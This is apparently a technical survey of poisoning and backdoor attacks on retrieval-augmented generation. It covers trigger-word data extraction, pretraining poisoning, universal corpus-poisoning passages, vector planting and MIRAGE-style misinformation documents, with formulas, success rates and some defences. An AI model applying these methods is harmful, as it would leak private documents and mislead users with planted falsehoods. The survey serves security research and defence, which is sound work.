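A backdoor in the generator can work even when no documents have been poisoned. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can use one to steal a company's private files. The attacker adds examples to the data used to fine-tune the generator. Each example's input contains documents, a question and a trigger word, and its correct output is a copy of the documents. The model learns to copy out its context whenever the trigger appears. Once a company has connected the model to its files, the attacker asks questions like any other user but includes the trigger word, and the model outputs the files retrieved for each question.

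With 5% of its fine-tuning data poisoned, Gemma-2B-IT repeated retrieved documents word for word in response to 94.1% of queries containing the trigger, averaged over four sets of medical questions. Earlier attacks that told this model to repeat its context worked less than 1% of the time. The backdoor was less reliable in some cases, and on one of the four sets Llama 3.1 8B repeated its documents only 30.6% of the time. Peng and colleagues also trained models to paraphrase the documents, which makes the leak harder to spot, and this worked 63.6% of the time on Gemma-2B-IT.

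A generator can also pick up a backdoor earlier, from the web pages in its original training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more data, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

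Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. After training, the researchers added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much less predictable each model's output became. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1%, about 600 times as much text.

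Souly and colleagues think the attack's success depends on how many times the model updates its parameters on poisoned text. When they put more poisoned examples into each update, the attack needed more of them in total. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data they are trained on. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

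One person could easily post 250 web pages, so this result makes backdoors in the generator more plausible than they seemed when an attacker had to train or fine-tune the model. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and nobody knows whether a subtler one would need more documents. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that companies do before release, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

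### Does the attacker have to change the query?

TrojanRAG's rare tokens and AgentPoison's optimised phrases are both open to the objection that attackers can rarely change what users type. The objection doesn't apply when the attacker is a user, as in the data-extraction attack, where the attacker types the trigger to steal from the company that owns the documents.

Phantom shows that names work as triggers even when the attacker doesn't tamper with users' queries. Chaudhari and colleagues built their documents using artificial queries, made by adding the trigger to unrelated questions, but tested them on real queries that mentioned Netflix or LeBron James.

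The grammar-error attack relies on mistakes that users make anyway. Long and colleagues allowed errors in up to about 10% of the words in each query, or one error in a ten-word question, compared with about 6% in the student essays. Some types of error worked better than others. When they trained retrievers on one type at a time, wrong verb forms brought up a poisoned passage for 20% of queries and wrong prepositions for only 2%.

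Tran and colleagues describe two attacks that put the trigger in the instructions accompanying a question. PR-Attack optimises a trigger in the instruction prompt together with the poisoned documents and a "soft prompt", which consists of learned vectors that the model processes like text. AIP, which needs no access to the model's parameters, hides a rare but natural phrase in an instruction and improves the phrase and the documents together by trial and selection. Both attacks work however users word their questions, but they require somebody to adopt the attacker's instructions. This is plausible if people copy prompts from websites or install shared templates, and one popular template could expose everyone who uses it.

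*MemoryDojo* (2026) models an attack on agents with a memory. The attacker tampers only with something the agent observes during one task, and changes neither the user's requests nor the operator's instructions. The agent saves the poisoned observation in its record of the task, and the poison takes effect when an ordinary request happens to retrieve that record. The attacker therefore doesn't need a special phrase to trigger it.

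Natural triggers make an attack more likely to be discovered. A system's testers could easily ask about Netflix and notice the result, but they would almost never type an optimised phrase. Long and colleagues likewise warn that very common triggers would expose their own attack. The attacker therefore has to choose between reaching more people and staying hidden for longer.

### Searching for a trigger in a model

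With Phantom or BadRAG, a defender can examine the planted document and may be able to spot it from query logs. Inspecting the corpus is much less useful when the trigger is in a model. In the data-extraction attack, every document in the corpus is genuine. In the grammar-error attack, the corpus contains planted passages, but the retriever holds the link between them and certain queries. Long and colleagues used a language model to score how natural these passages were, and the scores overlapped with those of ordinary Wikipedia text.

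A backdoor in a generator comes from documents in its training data, which a company using the model normally doesn't see. Even a company that had all the data might not find the backdoor. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that teaches a model how to respond to a particular prompt that never appears in the data.

The defender therefore has to search the model itself. Ordinary testing is unlikely to help, because the testers would have to include the trigger by chance. A common approach is to work backwards from the behaviour and look for a short string that produces it on many unrelated queries. For a suspected behaviour $b$ and a sample of queries $Q$, the defender looks for

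$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \log p(b \mid q \oplus \tau)$$

This is nearly the same calculation Phantom's attacker uses to make a generator follow a command. The defender can also use gradients to choose which tokens to try, which is essential because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token strings.

However, the defender has to guess $b$, and a search for insults won't uncover a backdoor that leaks documents. A guess at the trigger that is almost right can also look no better than a random one, since Souly and colleagues found that the models nearly always behaved normally when given strings that resembled the triggers. A string that works doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Phantom's optimised strings make unmodified models misbehave, so the defender needs to check whether the string also works on a clean model of the same kind.

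Souly and colleagues point to a 2024 competition to find universal jailbreak backdoors in aligned models, which are triggers that turn off a model's refusals for any request. They leave better detection methods to future work.

For a retriever, the defender could look for unusual clustering of query embeddings instead of bad behaviour. A trigger like AgentPoison's moves unrelated queries into one small region of the embedding space, so a defender could add candidate phrases to a varied set of queries and check whether any phrase makes them cluster. The phrase might not need to match the trigger exactly, since reworded versions of AgentPoison's trigger still worked. But ordinary words have a similar effect, because questions that mention Netflix really are about Netflix, so the defender would also have to check whether the documents those queries retrieve are related to the phrase.

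Once someone has used the trigger in a query, a defender can test that query. Xue and colleagues hide one word at a time and measure how the retrieval score changes. An ordinary query matches its document through its overall meaning, so hiding one word barely changes the score, but a query with a trigger loses most of its similarity to the poisoned document when the trigger is hidden. This worked for one-token triggers. With two-token triggers, the remaining token was often enough to retrieve the document, and hiding two tokens at a time fixed this. But the defender doesn't know how long the trigger is, and hiding more words also lowers the scores of ordinary queries, which makes them harder to distinguish from queries with triggers.

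All these searches assume that the trigger is a particular word or phrase. The grammar-error backdoor has no such phrase to reconstruct, because it responds to any of about a thousand small substitutions, such as "a" for "the".

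## How can one document be retrieved for many unrelated queries?

A planted document can be retrieved for many queries only if its embedding is close to all of theirs. Such a point often exists even when the queries are unrelated and their embeddings are far apart, because distances in a space with hundreds of dimensions behave differently than in two or three. Some ordinary documents are already close to many unrelated queries by accident.

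### Hubs and the empty centre

A document's k-occurrence is the number of queries for which a retriever returns it among the k nearest documents. Dividing this count by the total number of queries gives the document's exposure. With m queries and N documents, the average k-occurrence is mk/N, because each query returns k documents. In high-dimensional data, a few documents, called hubs, appear in far more result lists than average, while others, called antihubs, appear in none. *scikit-hubness* (2019) describes software for measuring and reducing this imbalance, and mentions odd music recommendations as one practical result.

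Hubs tend to lie near the middle of the data. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) calls this bias spatial centrality and describes it as growing with the number of dimensions. To see why hubs lie there, suppose points scatter independently around a centre, at an average squared distance of $r^2$ from it. The squared distance between two points then averages $2r^2$, because both deviate from the centre, so a typical point is about 1.4 times as far from another point as from the centre.

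In two dimensions, distances between points vary so much that most points have a neighbour closer than the centre. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all of these distances are close to the average, so even a point's nearest neighbour can be further away than the centre.

For the same reason, hardly any points lie at the centre. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found almost no HotpotQA passages near the overall mean. When they divided the passages into 100 clusters, the middle of each cluster was nearly empty too. Natural hubs are only somewhat more central than other documents, so an attacker who can place a document at the centre has little competition.

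Cosine similarity should remove this advantage, since it ignores the length of vectors and treats them as points on a sphere. If the points are spread evenly, none is more central than any other. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) tested this on simulated data by measuring the skewness of the k-occurrences, which is about zero when there are no hubs. Skewness rose to 11.6 as the number of dimensions increased, but stayed below 0.4 when every vector had length one.

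Many embedding models place all texts within a fairly narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a clearly positive cosine similarity. A document on the cone's axis is closer to other texts than they typically are to one another. The width of the cone varies a lot between models. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared toxic statements with unrelated search queries, the average cosine similarity was 0.69 for the retriever E5, 0.40 for GTR-T5 and 0.02 for MiniLM. They found that retrievers with more concentrated embeddings tended to be easier to attack.

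### How close can one document get to every query?

Let $q_1, \dots, q_n$ be the embeddings of n queries, each of length one, and suppose that every pair has the same cosine ρ. The attacker points the document in the direction of their mean, which is also the direction of their sum $s$. Each query has a dot product of 1 with itself and ρ with each of the others, so

$$q_i \cdot s = 1 + (n-1)\rho, \qquad \lVert s \rVert^2 = n\,[\,1 + (n-1)\rho\,]$$

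Dividing the first expression by the length of $s$ gives the document's cosine with each query:

$$\cos(q_i, s) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}} = \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

As n grows, the second term under the root approaches zero and the cosine tends to √ρ. Since √ρ is larger than ρ for any ρ between 0 and 1, the document is closer to every query than the queries are to each other.

| Number of queries | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
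|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Very many | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Most of the drop in cosine similarity comes from the first few queries. With ρ = 0.5, going from one query to three lowers the cosine by 0.18, while going from a hundred to a million lowers it by less than 0.01. If the queries have nothing in common, however, the cosine falls towards zero as their number grows, and no document can be retrieved for all of them.

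A document's average cosine similarity with a set of queries is its dot product with their mean, so the average is highest when the document points in the same direction as the mean. Any document that scores higher than this one on one query must score lower on another.

Real queries aren't all equally similar, but the square root of their average cosine with each other is still a good estimate of their average cosine with the mean. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, studied ImageBind, a model that embeds text and images in the same space. Its text embeddings had an average cosine of 0.219 with each other, which gives an estimate of 0.47. The measured average was 0.454.

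Whether this is close enough depends on the score needed to enter the top-k. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the k-th best document scores 0.65 for every query. A document at the mean then gets in however many queries there are, because its score never falls below 0.71. But if the k-th best document scores 0.75, the planted one works for three queries and fails for a hundred. If $t$ is the score needed and $t^2$ is greater than ρ, the largest number of queries that one document can serve is

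$$n_{\max} = \frac{1-\rho}{t^2-\rho}$$

The limit here is 0.5/0.0625, or eight queries. To reach more, the attacker has to plant several documents and aim each at a group of similar queries, for which ρ is higher. With ρ = 0.6, the score never falls below 0.77 however many queries the group contains, so the limit disappears.

A narrow cone also raises the scores of legitimate documents, so it doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. With E5, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that passages stuffed with the query itself scored 0.88 on average but reached the top ten only 59% of the time. The score needed to reach the top ten is therefore probably around 0.88. If unrelated queries have a cosine of about 0.69 with each other, like the statements and queries above, the best universal document would score only 0.83. Consistent with this, a single planted passage was retrieved for none of the test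 queries when they covered many subjects, and the attack needed many more passages to have an effect.

If a retriever uses the dot product, an attacker can also lengthen the document vector, which raises the score for every query it points towards. Doubling the vector's length halves the cosine similarity needed to reach a given score. With Contriever, a passage stuffed with the query scored 1.41 on average, while one that GASLITE had optimised for that query scored 3.45. Ben-Tov and Sharif found dot-product retrievers more vulnerable overall, which may partly explain why Contriever is so easy to attack. It can't be the whole explanation, since DPR also uses the dot product and is among the hardest to attack.

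The calculation also assumes that the attacker can put a document exactly where they want it, but there may be no text whose embedding lies at that point. Real text can come close. When GASLITE aimed a passage at a single query, the passage scored 0.97 on E5 and MiniLM but only 0.83 on Arctic (a perfect match would score 1). These passages had to begin with the attacker's message. Ben-Tov and Sharif also simulated a perfect attack on eight subjects by placing vectors exactly at the means of groups of queries. On every retriever, GASLITE's actual text achieved most of the simulated attack's success.

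### The first attack on unrelated queries

Zhong and colleagues were the first to show that this works on text retrievers with queries the attacker hasn't seen. Their attack looks for the passage $a$ with the highest average score over a set of training queries $Q$:

$$\max_a \; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E(q) \cdot E(a) \;=\; \max_a \; \bar{q} \cdot E(a)$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the mean of the query embeddings. The two sides are equal because an average of dot products is the dot product with the average, so a passage can be optimized for thousands of queries by maximizing its dot product with the single vector $\bar{q}$.

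Like the searches in Phantom and BadRAG, this search replaces tokens one at a time, but it starts from an ordinary passage instead of placeholders. Each passage has 50 tokens, and the search runs for 5,000 steps. To plant several passages, the attacker groups the queries with k-means, which divides points into clusters around their means, and then writes one passage for each group.

The table shows how often at least one planted passage entered the top 20 for unseen test queries. Both corpora contained millions of passages.

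| Retriever | Natural Questions, 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | MS MARCO, 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 34.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 11.6% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |

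A single passage was enough only for the original Contriever, which learned from unlabelled text. The other retrievers learned from questions paired with correct passages, which seems to make a universal passage much harder to find. But with 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack still succeeded on at least half of the Natural Questions queries for every retriever in the table.

The passages also worked on subjects far from the training queries. Zhong and colleagues added 50 passages, built for Contriever from Natural Questions, to other collections. At least one ranked in the top 20 for 94% of questions about finance, 90% of queries about COVID-19 research and 76% of queries in a collection of scientific papers. This would be expected if queries on all these subjects share the same cone. Overlap between the training and test queries didn't explain it.

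However, the cone is specific to each model. Passages built for Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on its fine-tuned version and never on retrievers from other families or on BM25, a traditional method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. When the team optimised passages for BM25, the search produced one common word repeated, which was not retrieved for any query either. Unrelated questions share few words other than common ones, and BM25 gives those little weight.

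ColBERT, which stores several vectors for each text instead of one, was an intermediate case. An attacker with fifty passages reached 11.5% of queries, or 20.1% with passages five times as long.

Most of these passages were gibberish, and making them carry a message made them less effective. When each passage had to begin with a fixed false claim, one passage was retrieved for 11.7% of Natural Questions queries on Contriever, down from 84.2% without the claim. With ten such passages, users would still see the claim on 59.6% of queries.

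Ben-Tov and Sharif also object that the attack optimises tokens, while a real attacker has to submit text. Converting the tokens to text and back can produce a quite different token sequence, with a different embedding. When they required the attack to survive this conversion and carry a message, 100 passages entered the top ten for less than 6% of varied MS MARCO queries. GASLITE discards any token replacement that wouldn't survive the conversion, and did better in the same test.

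### Better searches and smaller corpora

Finding a good passage is hard because a 30-token passage drawn from a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens has about $10^{135}$ possible versions. Zhong and colleagues' search is based on HotFlip, which picks a position at random and tries the most promising replacements there. If none helps, the search may later pick the same position and repeat the same tests.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* presents a more systematic method, AGGD. It tests the few replacements that the gradient ranks highest at every position, and moves further down each ranking when none of them helps. Testing several replacements at each position makes sense because the gradient ranked the best one first only 9% of the time but put it in the top ten 58% of the time.

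A single planted passage generated with AGGD ranked in the top 20 for 93.6% of MS MARCO queries on ANCE, compared with 76.2% for one generated with HotFlip. On Natural Questions, the figures were 80.9% and 65.7%. The two methods differed little on the original Contriever, where even random selection of candidate replacements reached 80.2% of Natural Questions queries. AGGD hardly helped against DPR trained on Natural Questions, where it reached 2.2%.

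These results seem to contradict the table above, in which one HotFlip passage reached only 1% of Natural Questions queries on ANCE. The main reason is probably corpus size, since the AGGD experiments used a random sample of 10,000 passages instead of millions. An attack that looks universal on a small test collection may therefore reach almost no queries in a large one. A company with only 10,000 documents may also be much easier to attack than research on Wikipedia suggests.

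### Adversarial hubs in image search

An attacker has an easier task with an image than with text, because pixels can change by tiny amounts while text can only change one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 100 text queries, then slightly altered an ordinary picture until its embedding was close to that average. They added the picture to a collection of 5,000 photographs and searched the collection with 25,000 captions.

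On average, each of 100 altered pictures ranked first for 21,136 captions, or 85% of them. An average photograph would rank first for five captions, and the strongest natural hub did so for 102. This difference supports the idea that the centre is normally empty. When the researchers aimed at the most central of their 100 sample queries instead of the mean, the altered picture ranked first for only 11.8% of captions, so even the most central real query was a poor substitute for the mean.

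The attack worked so well because the correct photographs scored low. In ImageBind, a photograph and its own caption had an average cosine of only 0.311, since the model keeps images and text in somewhat separate regions. The altered picture averaged 0.392 across all the captions, which is below the 0.454 at the exact mean but enough to beat most of the correct photographs.

When the queries were images too, the advantage largely disappeared. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, the altered picture ranked first for only 5.5% of the query photographs on ImageBind. It entered the top ten for 87.7%, but the top ten is easy to reach in a collection that small. Searching text with text is more like searching images with images, because queries and documents lie close together and relevant documents score high. The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many queries can retrieve the same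 document in an ordinary RAG system.

The hundred sample queries were enough to estimate the centre, and using more barely improved the results. The source of the queries mattered much more. When Zhang and colleagues sampled video captions instead, the picture ranked first for 35.8% of the photograph captions. When they sampled descriptions of birds, it ranked first for 4.8%. An attacker who samples the wrong kind of query finds the centre of a different part of the space.

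### Dividing the queries among many documents

In ordinary text retrieval, the attacker usually needs several documents and has to decide which queries each should cover. UniC-RAG, an attack by Geng and colleagues, focuses on this decision. It divides 500 known queries on mixed subjects into 100 groups and plants one text for each group.

Zhong and colleagues formed the groups with k-means, which doesn't control group size. Some groups end up with more than 25 queries and others with only one. A text for a large group has to compromise between too many queries, and a text for a single query is mostly wasted. UniC-RAG instead starts each group with a random query and keeps adding the most similar remaining query until the group reaches its set size, here five.

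The groups have to be balanced, and the queries within each group have to be similar. On Natural Questions, with five texts retrieved, the retrieval success rate was 72.2% for random groups of five, 82.0% for K-means groups and 94.2% for the balanced groups. On HotpotQA, the grouping method made almost no difference, since even random groups reached 98.6%.

Each text has two parts, as in PoisonedRAG, because being retrieved doesn't by itself change the answer. One part changes the answer by instructing the generator, for example, to refuse the question or send the user to a website. The attacker can use the same instruction in all 100 texts because the goal is the same for every query. The other part, which gets the text retrieved, is a 50-token string that the attacker optimises for each group while keeping the instruction fixed. Starting the search for each new string from the previous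 one, which already works for some queries, raised retrieval success on Natural Questions by about five percentage points.

Geng and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets of between 3.7 and 47.8 million texts each, retrieving 5, 10 or 20 texts per query. The table shows averages over all these settings. Both rates are calculated over all 500 queries, and an attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's link.

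| Attack | Planted texts | Retrieval success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning (Zhong and colleagues) | 100 | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Corpus poisoning plus an instruction | 100 | 76.4% | 62.3% |
| UniC-RAG | 100 | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| A copied question plus an instruction | 100 | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| A copied question plus an instruction | 500 | 95.6% | 95.5% |

Plain corpus poisoning got its passages into the results for three-quarters of the queries but never produced the link, because the passages didn't contain one. Adding an instruction raised attack success to 62.3%. The rest of UniC-RAG's advantage comes from how it groups the queries and searches for each text.

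The last row shows that an attacker who already knows the 500 queries can do better than UniC-RAG, without gradients, by copying each query into a separate text. UniC-RAG needs fewer texts, one for every five queries, but they have less influence over the answer once retrieved. The attack succeeded about 87% of the time when the system retrieved a UniC-RAG text, and almost always when it retrieved a copied question. The optimised string probably distracts the model from the instruction. Making the string longer improved retrieval, but beyond a certain length attack success began to fall.

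When the system retrieved five texts per query on HotpotQA, UniC-RAG made it refuse about 85% of queries, but got the generator to output a harmful computer command for only 46% to 57%. Retrieval success on HotpotQA also depended on the retriever, falling from 99.6% with Contriever, which most of the tests used, to 61.4% with one version of DPR.

Coverage falls as more queries share each text, as the cosine formula predicts. Geng and colleagues planted only the two texts built for two large k-means groups, which together held 54 queries. At least one of the texts was retrieved for 53.7% of those queries. When all 100 k-means texts were in the corpus, retrieval success on HotpotQA was 99.8%, so texts built for other groups must have been retrieved for nearly all of the queries that these two missed. This overlap may also explain why UniC-RAG still had a retrieval success rate above 90% with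 2,000 queries, or 20 for each text.

The decline is much steeper when the attacker targets queries in general. In GASLITE's general attack, each of the 100 passages had to represent 250 sample queries, and together they reached at most 20% of unseen queries on most retrievers. The two results aren't directly comparable, because UniC-RAG was tested on the same 500 queries it was optimised for and Contriever is unusually weak. Still, they suggest that the 93.2% applies to an attack on a list of known queries and is a poor guide to how many of a system's users the same texts would reach.

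### Planting vectors instead of text

The attackers above all need to find a text or an image whose embedding lands near the centre. An attacker who can write vectors directly into the database can skip this step. Such an attacker can exploit the fact that people share datasets with the embeddings already computed, and a company may load both the text and the vectors without checking that they match. In the Black-Hole Attack, Li and colleagues place vectors near the centre of the stored documents' embeddings and attach harmful text to them. Any text will work, because the retriever compares only the vectors.

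The attacker needs no queries, because they can use the centre of the document vectors in place of the centre of the query vectors. To estimate that centre, they need the stored vectors, a sample of them, or a similar public dataset.

In a varied corpus, spreading the planted vectors among many centres worked better than putting them all at one. Li and colleagues took 100,000 passages from each of three datasets and planted 1,000 vectors in each sample, or 1% of its size. When they put all the vectors at the overall centre, these filled about 30% of the top-ten places. When they divided the passages into 100 clusters and spread the vectors among the cluster centres, the share rose to about 80%. With exact search and cosine similarity, the retrieval success rate was between 77% and 99.9%, depending on the dataset and the embedding model.

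The team also tried to prove that the centre attracts most points. Their theorem assumes that embeddings are normally distributed and vary in enough directions relative to the logarithm of the number of documents. The cone must also not be too narrow, because a few dominant directions would make distances less predictable. For a million documents with typical measured values, the theorem implies at least a 90% probability that the centre is closer to a given document than any other document is.

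Real embeddings behaved differently, probably because real documents form clusters by subject, which the theorem leaves out. In a database of 100,000 passages, the overall centre was the nearest point for only 39% to 66% of vectors by straight-line distance, and the share fell as the database grew. Within clusters of about 100 passages, the cluster's centre was nearest for at least 84% of vectors, or 74% by cosine.

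The 1% figure means ten planted vectors per cluster on average, exactly enough to fill a top-ten list. On HotpotQA, planting one, five and ten vectors per cluster filled 19%, 48% and 94% of the places, and planting fifteen added nothing. An attacker who wants only one result in each list could plant fewer.

This attack still uses far more poison than the text attacks. One per cent of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages would be 88,000 vectors, while GASLITE used 100 passages. The attack also adds many near-identical vectors that are retrieved for many queries, a pattern hub scanners look for.

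Li and colleagues attacked LongRAG, a question-answering system, and measured how well its answers matched the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The attack lowered the score from 49.7 to 24.6 on HotpotQA and from 20.9 to 3.2 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. Li and colleagues suggest that the generator could still answer some of the HotpotQA questions from its own knowledge.

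An operator can block this method by computing every embedding from the text itself. The planted passages' embeddings would then reflect their words, and the attacker would again have to search for a text whose embedding lies near the centre.

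## How can documents be poisoned without knowing what users will ask?

An attacker who can't see users' questions can still guess many of them from a document that answers them. For example, people who ask about a drug trial will mostly want to know whether the drug worked and what its side effects were. In MIRAGE, the attack by Chen and colleagues, a language model guesses these questions, and the attacker plants a false version of the document written to suit them. The false version reads like ordinary prose, and the text detectors Chen and colleagues tried seldom caught it.

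### Predicting the questions

Suppose the attacker wants to replace a fact $f$ with a false claim $f'$. Let $Q(f)$ be the distribution of questions that users might ask about the fact. The best document to plant is

$$d^* = \arg\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q(f)}\big[\, R(q, d)\; G(q, f', d) \,\big]$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the document enters the top-k for question $q$, $G$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim, and each is 0 otherwise. Since the two are multiplied, a question counts only if both are 1. To attack a whole document, the attacker averages this quantity over all the facts to be falsified.

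The attacker can't calculate any of this directly, because $Q(f)$ is unknown and the victim's models are inaccessible. MIRAGE therefore uses substitutes for both. A language model lists the facts in the source document and writes questions about them from the perspectives of six kinds of reader, ranging from beginner to expert. Chen and colleagues based these readers on a 1987 model of how people look for information. The language model then rewrites the document around the false claim and includes some of the questions in the text.

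The attacker improves this draft over as many as 20 rounds. In each round, a language model compares the best and worst drafts so far, explains the difference, and writes new versions of the best one. Each draft's score is

$$S(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, S_{\text{ret}}(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, S_{\text{mis}}(d)$$

The first part uses a stand-in retriever to measure how similar the draft is to a sample of the invented questions. The second measures how often a stand-in generator repeats the false claim when given both the draft and the genuine document. Both parts range from 0 to 100.

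This score only approximates the real objective, because it adds the two parts instead of multiplying them. A very persuasive draft that no retriever would return could still score 50, despite being useless to the attacker. When Chen and colleagues increased the weight on retrieval, the success rate among retrieved documents fell from 80% at low weights to 68% at high ones, because the drafts contained more keywords at the expense of a coherent argument.

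### Results for one fact and for a whole document

Most earlier tests used short passages, where little other text competes with a false claim. The passages in Natural Questions average about 470 characters. Chen and colleagues used biomedical abstracts from BioASQ (1,480 characters on average), financial reports from FinQA (3,970) and articles about recent events from TiEBe (8,300). These three corpora are small, however, with about 40,000, 2,100 and 3,100 documents respectively.

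They ran 1,000 trials on each dataset. In each trial, they planted one false document alongside the genuine one, asked a question that the dataset pairs with the genuine document, and removed the false document afterward. The attacker never saw the question. The retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, returned five documents, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answer. A third model judged whether the answer reflected the false claim. On TiEBe, its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators.

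Chen and colleagues count attack success only among trials in which the system retrieved the planted document. The table therefore shows each rate multiplied by the retrieval success rate, which gives the attack's success rate over all trials. The last column shows the same product for a version of PoisonedRAG that copies MIRAGE's invented questions into a false document.

| Target | Dataset | Retrieved | Success once retrieved | Success over all trials | PoisonedRAG, all trials |
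|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | BioASQ | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% | 39.2% |
| One fact | FinQA | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 83.3% |
| One fact | TiEBe | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 54.3% |
| Whole document | BioASQ | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% | 8.5% |
| Whole document | FinQA | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% | 16.8% |
| Whole document | TiEBe | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 11.8% |

PoisonedRAG normally needs the user's exact question, but it did fairly well with invented questions. This suggests that much of MIRAGE's success comes from guessing the questions, which any attacker with a language model could do. MIRAGE's more elaborate rewriting added about 20 percentage points for a single fact on BioASQ and TiEBe, but almost nothing for whole documents on FinQA.

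Text that was retrieved often but was unconvincing again had little effect on answers. Chen and colleagues also adapted the gradient-based attack of Zhong and colleagues, giving it the same invented questions and a stand-in retriever. When the target was a whole BioASQ document, the system retrieved this attack's text in 48.9% of trials, more often than MIRAGE's. When retrieved, however, the text swayed only 14.9% of answers, so the attack succeeded in about 7% of all trials.

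Chen and colleagues also started from a minimal version of MIRAGE and added its steps one at a time, attacking single facts on BioASQ.

| Version | Retrieved | Success once retrieved | Success over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal version | 47.2% | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Adding a list of the source's facts | 60.4% | 52.0% | 31.4% |
| Adding questions to the text | 65.6% | 52.3% | 34.3% |
| Adding revision for retrieval | 74.2% | 60.8% | 45.1% |
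| Adding the six kinds of reader | 80.3% | 61.4% | 49.3% |
| Adding revision for persuasion | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |

Even the minimal version misled the system in nearly a quarter of trials, so a false document on the right subject can mislead it with little refinement. The two kinds of revision helped most, adding 10 or 11 points each. Revising for persuasion made the document slightly harder to retrieve, but its effect on the answers more than made up for this. The six kinds of reader, which take up much of the paper's argument, added only about four points.

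### The cost of breadth

Attacking a whole document instead of one fact cut the success rate from 59% to 19% on BioASQ and from 95% to 17% on FinQA. Part of the loss comes from retrieval, since one embedding has to match questions about many different facts. The invented questions are also less similar to the real ones, with an average cosine similarity on BioASQ of 0.69 when they were invented for the whole document, compared with 0.82 when they were invented for the specific fact.

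On TiEBe, nearly all the drop in attack success came after retrieval. The planted document still entered the top five in 90% of trials, but its success rate once it was retrieved fell from 75% to 17.5%. A long article with many small changes probably supports each false claim less strongly than one rewritten around a single claim. The planted version also keeps some of the original facts, so it can't mislead anyone who asks about those.

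An attack with a lower success rate can still mislead more people if it affects more questions. On BioASQ, an attacker who falsifies one fact misleads 59% of the people who ask about that fact, while one who falsifies the whole document misleads 19% of the people who ask about anything in it. The narrow attack therefore misleads more people only if that fact accounts for more than about 32% of the questions. The threshold is about 18% on FinQA and 21% on TiEBe. An attacker who wants to change what people believe about an election result would choose the narrow attack, while one who wants to make a reference source generally unreliable might prefer the broad one.

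Breadth costs even more when the questions have no subject in common, as in GASLITE's general attack. MIRAGE doesn't attempt this.

### What the tests assume

In MIRAGE's single-fact test, the attacker knows the correct answer as well as the subject of the questions. A language model receives that answer and invents questions that would lead to it, and the real test question has the same answer. The test therefore shows that the attack can work without knowing a question's wording, but not that an attacker could predict which facts people will ask about. The whole-document test, with success rates of 16% to 19%, is a better guide to what happens when the attacker can't predict the question.

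The attacker also starts from the exact document that the system holds, but this affected the results only slightly. When Chen and colleagues gave the attacker a paraphrase of the source instead, success over all BioASQ trials fell from 59% to 52% for one fact and from 19% to 17% for a whole document. An attacker could therefore work from another article that makes the same claims.

The amount of competing evidence mattered more. The main tests include only one designated correct document for each question, but a real collection might contain several that agree. With five correct versions in the corpus, the attack's success rate when a false document was retrieved fell from 78% to 63% for a single fact. False documents were also retrieved less often, so the attack succeeded in less than 48% of all trials. Planting more false documents raised the success rate when one was retrieved, reaching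 90% with five.

Because the attacker tests drafts on stand-in models, the attack works only if the victim's models respond similarly. They did in these experiments: documents improved with one of OpenAI's embedding models entered the top five 75% of the time on BGE-M3, a retriever from a different developer. MIRAGE probably transfers better than the gradient-based passages of Zhong and colleagues because it relies on the meaning of the text, which all good retrievers are designed to capture, rather than on one model's quirks. Combining the main retriever with a keyword search, or adding a reranker, lowered the poisoned documents' retrieval rate by only two or three percentage points.

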